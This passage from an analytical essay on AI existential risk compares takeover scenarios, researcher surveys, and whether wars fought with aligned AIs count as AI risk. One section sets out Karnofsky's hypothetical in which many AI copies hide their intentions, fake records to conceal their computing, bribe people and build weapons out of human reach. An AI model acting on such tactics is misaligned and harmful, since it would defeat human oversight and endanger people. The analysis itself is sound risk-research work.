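The comparison is most useful for judging how bad the AIs' goals are. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the AIs have to keep a wide range of measurements and human judgements looking good. Killing everyone would be hard to do without making some of those measurements look bad, so Clarke and Martin put the chance that the AIs leave some humans alone at perhaps 50%. The companies' AIs in the Production Web pursue only output. They have no reason to keep other measurements looking good, so they can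 start using up water and oxygen as soon as humans are too weak to stop them, and extinction is the only likely result.

AIs with worse goals also cause more visible accidents before the catastrophe. A scenario with many such accidents needs a reason why people kept using the AIs, and Clarke and Martin think that reason would have to be unusually intense competition.

They list two more variables that would have separated the cases discussed here, but leave both for later work. These are how similar the AIs are to each other and whether they cooperate or fight. On this subject, they say only that AIs with similar goals, or AIs that are good at cooperating, could take control with less individual ability because they could pool their resources.

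As a result, the word "many" in the table covers different situations. In the flash economy, groups of AIs agree to divide up the planet. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the AIs might never exchange a message. A reliable way to stop AIs from making deals with each other might prevent the first catastrophe but have no effect on the second.

### What researchers expected in 2020

Clarke had also helped to ask researchers which scenarios they believed. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. An early draft of the full paper gave these averages:

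| Scenario | Average probability | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| One superintelligence takes over | 16% | Single AI |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | 18% | Misaligned AIs acting separately |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | 16% | Misaligned AIs acting separately |
| War or misuse | 26% | Aligned AIs serving rivals, at least in part |
| Other | 25% | Unclear |

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding. The summary that Clarke and colleagues published gives slightly different averages, with war and misuse each at 15% or more.)

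Even in 2020, researchers put only about a sixth of the risk on the best-known scenario. Of those who replied, 69% had lowered their estimate for it since they started in the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these researchers may have come to think something else would happen first, rather than finding the scenario less believable. They also note that nearly all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

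Individual answers varied widely around the averages. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had picked their answers at random.

The survey didn't list misaligned AIs acting together as a separate scenario. It described part 2 of *What failure looks like* as several AIs accidentally learning to seek influence and "then failing catastrophically" once they are capable enough. A respondent who expected AIs to conspire could have put that probability under part 2, under "other", or even under the single superintelligence if they thought of the conspirators as one system. The survey therefore can't show how many researchers took coordination seriously. It is also old, since respondents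 answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

A newer survey suggests that interest in the aligned case has grown. The 59 respondents, surveyed in February 2026, were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%. Forty-three wanted more or much more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on work against misaligned AI takeover, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned the other way.

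These answers are about where to put extra effort, so they don't imply that the respondents thought a human dictator was more likely than a rogue AI. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them widely read memos that promoted this priority. Again, nobody asked whether misaligned AIs would work together.

### From "many AIs" to "the AIs"

Several authors describe a world with many AIs and then, a few paragraphs later, write about what "the AIs" want or plan to do. This treats a population as something close to a single agent, and the reader may not notice that doing so requires a reason.

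Carlsmith's 2021 argument is a mild example. It has six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones for granted:

1. By 2070 people will be able to build AIs that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such AIs.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
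4. Some of the AIs that people use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Premises 4 and 5 of Carlsmith's report concern the combined effect of all the AIs involved, so many competing AIs would be enough to satisfy them. Carlsmith adds that even uncoordinated misbehaviour could add up to a catastrophe that no single AI caused. In a reader discussion of Clarke and Martin's comparison, Carlsmith confirmed that he meant the report to apply whether there was one powerful AI or several.

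But premise 4 requires only *some* AIs to be misaligned. When Carlsmith explains why humans would be in a weak position with many AIs around, he supposes that "basically all" of the most capable ones are seeking power and that they control most of the world's scientific and economic growth. Suppose companies use 200 powerful AIs, each with an independent 1% chance of going rogue. There is an 87% chance that at least one will, but on average only two will, and the other 198 could help stop them. Getting from "some" to "basically all" requires a reason why the AIs would fail together. Carlsmith mentions one, widespread problems with alignment methods, but the report doesn't show how much different developers' AIs would share those problems.

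Karnofsky makes a larger assumption, but says so upfront. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He then considers whether they could win without being any cleverer than people. Because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and equal to perhaps 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

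These AIs could earn money, rent more computers and make more copies. They would behave well most of the time, like a population that hates its government but waits for a real chance of winning. They might persuade or bribe people to buy property for them, or fake a company's records so that its servers seem busy with ordinary work. Once they had a place where people couldn't shut them down, they could develop weapons there.

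One objection is that if many companies and governments have AIs, these will balance each other. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power won't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans," he writes. That follows only if every AI is on the same side. His several hundred million AIs begin as copies of one system, and copies might well share a goal. But he also says that humans would be in particular trouble if AIs across the world joined in, including the ones people were trying to use for their defence. Those AIs might come from other companies, and the fact that the original AIs are copies of each other is no reason to expect these others to help them.

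A reader asked whether AIs would share many goals, or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people. Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the scope of his essay and had no clear answer, but he thought both were at least reasonably likely if developers used very similar methods. So his essay makes a good case that a large enough group of AIs could overpower humans, but offers almost no argument that AIs would be able and willing to form such a group.

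Other writers can then repeat the conclusion. Bales and colleagues cite Karnofsky when they say that AIs might seize a great deal of power through sheer numbers, and they keep his condition, "if these systems cooperated". But the two arguments they review, that AIs would seek power and that AIs' abilities might grow very quickly, give no reason to expect cooperation. If anything, an AI that wants power has a reason to keep it from other AIs.

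AI 2027 does more than most to explain how misaligned AIs would cooperate, because it describes how two of them would negotiate a treaty and enforce it. Christiano's 2019 stories don't need that explanation, since his AIs can fail separately. He has to explain instead why enough AIs would fail before people could correct the earlier failures, and his explanation is a shared shock such as a war.

One way to test any of these arguments is to replace "the AIs" with particular systems. The claim that the AIs would wait for an opportunity and then act together sounds less natural when one is an American company's AI and the other is a Chinese company's, with different training and perhaps different goals. The claim could still be true, but the reader is more likely to ask what each AI would gain from acting together.

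Writers often treat humans as a single side too. A reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argued that future wars are unlikely to be fought between AIs on one side and humans on the other. One coalition of AIs and humans might fight another, which the reader thought would be a terrible war rather than an AI takeover. The same reader expected AIs to prefer trade and law to violence. Someone else replied that AIs could ruin humanity without breaking the law, for example by getting politicians to legalise the heat from their factories and then building so many that the oceans boil. Gradual disempowerment is a less dramatic version of the same worry. The factory example leaves open which AIs own the factories and whether the other AIs would lose enough from them to object.

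In his recent warnings, Christiano doesn't specify how many AIs would be involved. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September that Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Wells quotes him warning in Toronto in November of a takeover by "AI systems pursuing goals". These could be one company's models, several companies' models in an alliance, or many AIs with nothing in common except that humans can't stop them. In a passage that Gibbs quotes, Christiano described how "an AI system" might divide its human opponents, but he may have chosen a single system only as an example, since one is easier to imagine than many. His estimates of takeover risk cover the single-system case and both cases of many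 misaligned AIs together, so they aren't evidence that any one of these is more likely than the others.

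## Whether a war fought with aligned AIs counts as AI existential risk

Christiano's estimates leave out a war between governments whose AIs obey them, because no AI takes over in such a war. Other researchers count it as an existential risk from AI. That label fits only if the war is an existential catastrophe and AI is its cause in some sense that matters. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI is the cause, but many terrible wars would not be existential catastrophes.

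### When a war would be existential

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts three outcomes as existential: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A war that causes none of these isn't existential, however many people it kills. To recover from a collapse, survivors would have to restore enough for a viable human future, but not today's institutions or technology.

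A nuclear war might not meet this standard. The scientist Michael Vermeer points out in an article carried by Common Dreams (2025) that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. A nuclear war started by an AI would therefore probably leave survivors, and a few thousand people might be enough to repopulate the world eventually. Even a germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer and his colleagues still considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, so a war with engineered germs is a stronger candidate than a nuclear one.

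Survivors could also fail to rebuild, though Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, consider this extremely unlikely. They count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk too, so a war that produced one could qualify without killing many people.

Lists of "catastrophic" AI risks often set a much lower threshold. *Against racing to AGI* requires 100 million deaths, a little over 1% of the people now alive, or something comparably bad. Grey and Segerie use the term for disasters that affect about 10% of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes only events that kill all or almost all humans. But "almost all" could cover a war that left 800,000 survivors, and humanity might recover from that.

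### Four tests of whether AI was the cause

Suppose that each of these wars does end in an existential catastrophe:

- **False alarm.** An AI warning system wrongly reports an attack, and the country it was protecting launches its nuclear weapons.
- **Preventive war.** A government attacks a rival to stop it from finishing a powerful AI, and the war escalates.
- **Obedient weapons.** One side's AI weapons do exactly what its leaders order and win the war, but they do so much damage that nobody on either side survives.
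- **Ordinary nuclear war.** Two governments fight over a border. Both armies use AI for things like payroll, but the war would have gone the same way without it.

The table applies four possible tests to them.

| | Did AI make the difference? | Did AI raise the probability? | Did an AI's own goals drive the harm? | Could different decisions about AI have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |
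| Preventive war | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Obedient weapons | Yes, if older weapons would have left survivors | Probably | No | Yes |
| Ordinary nuclear war | No | No | No | Perhaps |

The first test is close to how people usually talk about causes, but it can give strange results. If an AI and an old radar both report the same imaginary attack, and either report would have been enough to start the war, then by this test neither made a difference. The test also requires knowing what would have happened without the AI. The two countries in the false alarm example might have gone to war a year later anyway.

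Looking at probability avoids having to settle this for a particular war. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is *p*<sub>0</sub> = 1% a year without AI and *p*<sub>1</sub> = 1.5% with it. If one then breaks out, nobody may be able to tell whether AI was responsible, just as a doctor often can't tell whether smoking caused a particular patient's cancer. But if AI only adds wars and never prevents any, the share of wars it is responsible for is

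(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>

which here is one third.

But AI might prevent some wars. Suppose an army has a warning system with a 1% chance per year of starting a war by mistake, and replaces it with an AI that has a 0.5% chance. The AI has made the world safer. But if it starts a war by raising a false alarm that the old system wouldn't have raised, it has still made the difference between peace and war. The table includes the word "usually" because of cases like this.

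None of the four wars happens because an AI pursues goals its principal didn't intend. The warning system is merely faulty, as in Flash War. The AI that provokes the preventive war may not exist yet, and the obedient weapons pursue their leaders' goals.

Clarke and colleagues used the last and broadest test in their 2020 survey. They counted an existential catastrophe as "due to AI" if people could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noticed that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if someone had built one by then. The survey's organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clearer to respondents. Another reader objected that the definition combined the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little. The organisers replied that humanity could have avoided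 either catastrophe by making different decisions about AI.

The objection seems right for most purposes. The reasoning it disputes would also make an asteroid impact an AI catastrophe if a more advanced AI could have deflected the asteroid. A total that includes such cases doesn't help anyone decide whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

Clarke and colleagues defined the survey's "war" scenario more strictly, requiring that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI and that its immediate cause was deliberate human action, such as using nuclear weapons. An ordinary nuclear war could therefore satisfy the survey's general definition without fitting the war scenario. So could a false alarm, if machines launched the missiles without waiting for a human decision.

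### Accident, misuse and structural risk

In 2019 researchers commonly divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where people use it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division overlooks the harm a technology can do by changing the situations in which people make decisions. They called this structural risk.

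Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of the railways before the First World War. According to one prominent account, Europe's interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a huge war. Historians still debate how much this mattered. The trains worked as intended, and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect on a nuclear crisis by making hidden missiles easier to find. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the fighting might not involve AI.

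A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and stopping a malicious user might prevent misuse. But when the risk is structural, as in Critch's agent-agnostic processes, changing one person's behaviour makes little difference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

The preventive war is the clearest structural example of the four. The obedient weapons are harder to classify. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* counts using aligned AIs to wage an extinction-level war as misuse, but the 2020 survey's misuse scenario excluded catastrophes caused by misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI. So two researchers could agree about how likely such a war is and still give very different estimates for "misuse".

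The false alarm could have structural causes, even though it looks like an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they worried that an overcautious car would look bad next to competitors' cars. Similarly, an army could remove safety checks from its warning system if it feared that a rival would respond faster.

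*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* uses the Uber crash to argue that structure is a way of looking at a risk rather than a separate category of risk. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, because accidents and misuse can also result from bad incentives. It is more useful to ask how much changing those incentives would reduce a particular risk. The post also suggests the label "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI" for harms whose immediate cause needn't involve AI, and this label fits the preventive war well.

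One participant in a discussion of the post suggested borrowing a scale from law that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. On this scale, leaders who wanted to win and knew that their obedient weapons might kill everyone would be reckless, even though they never aimed for extinction.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Clarke and Martin's definition of AI takeover excludes all four wars. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, also considers only misaligned power-seeking, but names misuse and interactions between several agents as other routes to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists nuclear conflict and misaligned superintelligence as separate sources of existential catastrophe, so it is unclear which category would include a nuclear war that began with an AI's false alarm.

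The best reason for a narrow definition is that it makes clear what alignment can fix. If "AI risk" covers only harm from AIs with the wrong goals, solving alignment would remove all of it, so an estimate of the risk is also an estimate of how much solving alignment would help. This no longer holds if the estimate includes wars between people with obedient AIs. A narrow definition also keeps the category from growing just because AI is spreading, since every war will involve AI once every army uses it.

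The best reason to define AI existential risk broadly is that better alignment wouldn't prevent deaths in a war fought with aligned AIs, so people who think only about misalignment may ignore them. A government might hear that researchers had solved alignment and conclude that AI no longer threatened humanity's survival. Alignment could even make some wars more likely. Commanders have more reason to use weapons that reliably obey them, and a rival's AI project is more threatening if the AI will faithfully serve the rival.

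*Against racing to AGI* takes the broad view, listing preventive war and the misuse of aligned AGI alongside takeover by misaligned AGI. It also argues that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. For example, someone who thinks AIs will never have goals of their own can still worry that governments will fight over AI. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat an AI acting on its own as one category of harm, "rather than a definition of existential AI risk".

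It seems best to use the broad definition for AI existential risk and to give a separate figure for misalignment. The false alarm, the preventive war and the obedient weapons would then all count as AI existential risk if the outcome was existential, but none would count as misalignment risk. The ordinary nuclear war would count as neither. This approach follows the first two tests, so it still requires a judgement about how much AI contributed, and people will disagree about that in many real cases.

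### Counting the same war twice

Definitions also matter when people add up risks. Suppose the true chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 8% from misaligned AIs, 2% from nuclear wars that AI causes and 1% from other nuclear wars. If at most one of these can happen, the total is 11%. Now suppose one specialist estimates the risk from AI, another estimates the risk from nuclear war, and a government adds the two estimates.

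| Who includes the nuclear wars that AI causes? | AI estimate | Nuclear estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both specialists | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| Only the AI specialist | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Neither specialist | 8% | 1% | 9% |

Double counting makes the total too high, but the two specialists could just as easily both leave these wars out. The AI specialist might leave them to nuclear experts, while the nuclear specialist might base an estimate on the decades since 1945, when AI played almost no part in nuclear decisions.

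Removing the overlap may not be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki show that expected losses from different dangers add up correctly, even if the dangers are related, as long as no loss is counted twice. But one danger can change the losses from another. A cyberattack might do little harm in peacetime but enormous harm during a nuclear crisis, so an estimate that assumes peace would be too low.

Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios in their survey overlapped, so the 26% that respondents gave to war and misuse is only a rough guide to how much of the risk would remain if AIs were aligned.

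### Choosing a remedy

One reader tried to derive research priorities from the survey's results by matching each scenario with a field of research, and concluded that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke and colleagues replied that fields and scenarios don't match one to one, since some improvements in cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

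The four wars show why the cause of a catastrophe doesn't determine the remedy. Research on reliability would help prevent the war started by a false alarm, but so would giving officers more time to check the alarm. For the preventive war, the remedy depends on what the attacker fears. If it fears that its rival will lose control of its AI, good evidence of alignment might reassure it. If it fears domination, the same evidence could make it more likely to attack, and the two governments would need limits on AI that both could verify.

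One clear benefit of aligning the obedient weapons is that they will stop if their leaders order a ceasefire. Arms control is needed to prevent governments from building or using such destructive weapons. Reducing the risk of the ordinary nuclear war requires diplomacy and smaller arsenals, and smaller arsenals would also make a false alarm less deadly.

Agreements between countries are harder to enforce than domestic laws, because no authority stands above governments. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that an agreement needs a shared idea of the problem, a consensus on where to draw the lines, a way to monitor them, and the political means to punish violations. They want social scientists and historians to help, because many of them study how unwanted wars and other disasters happen. They also point out that rivals have managed this before, at least for a while. One of their examples is the Anti-Ballistic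 Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences until the United States withdrew 30 years later.
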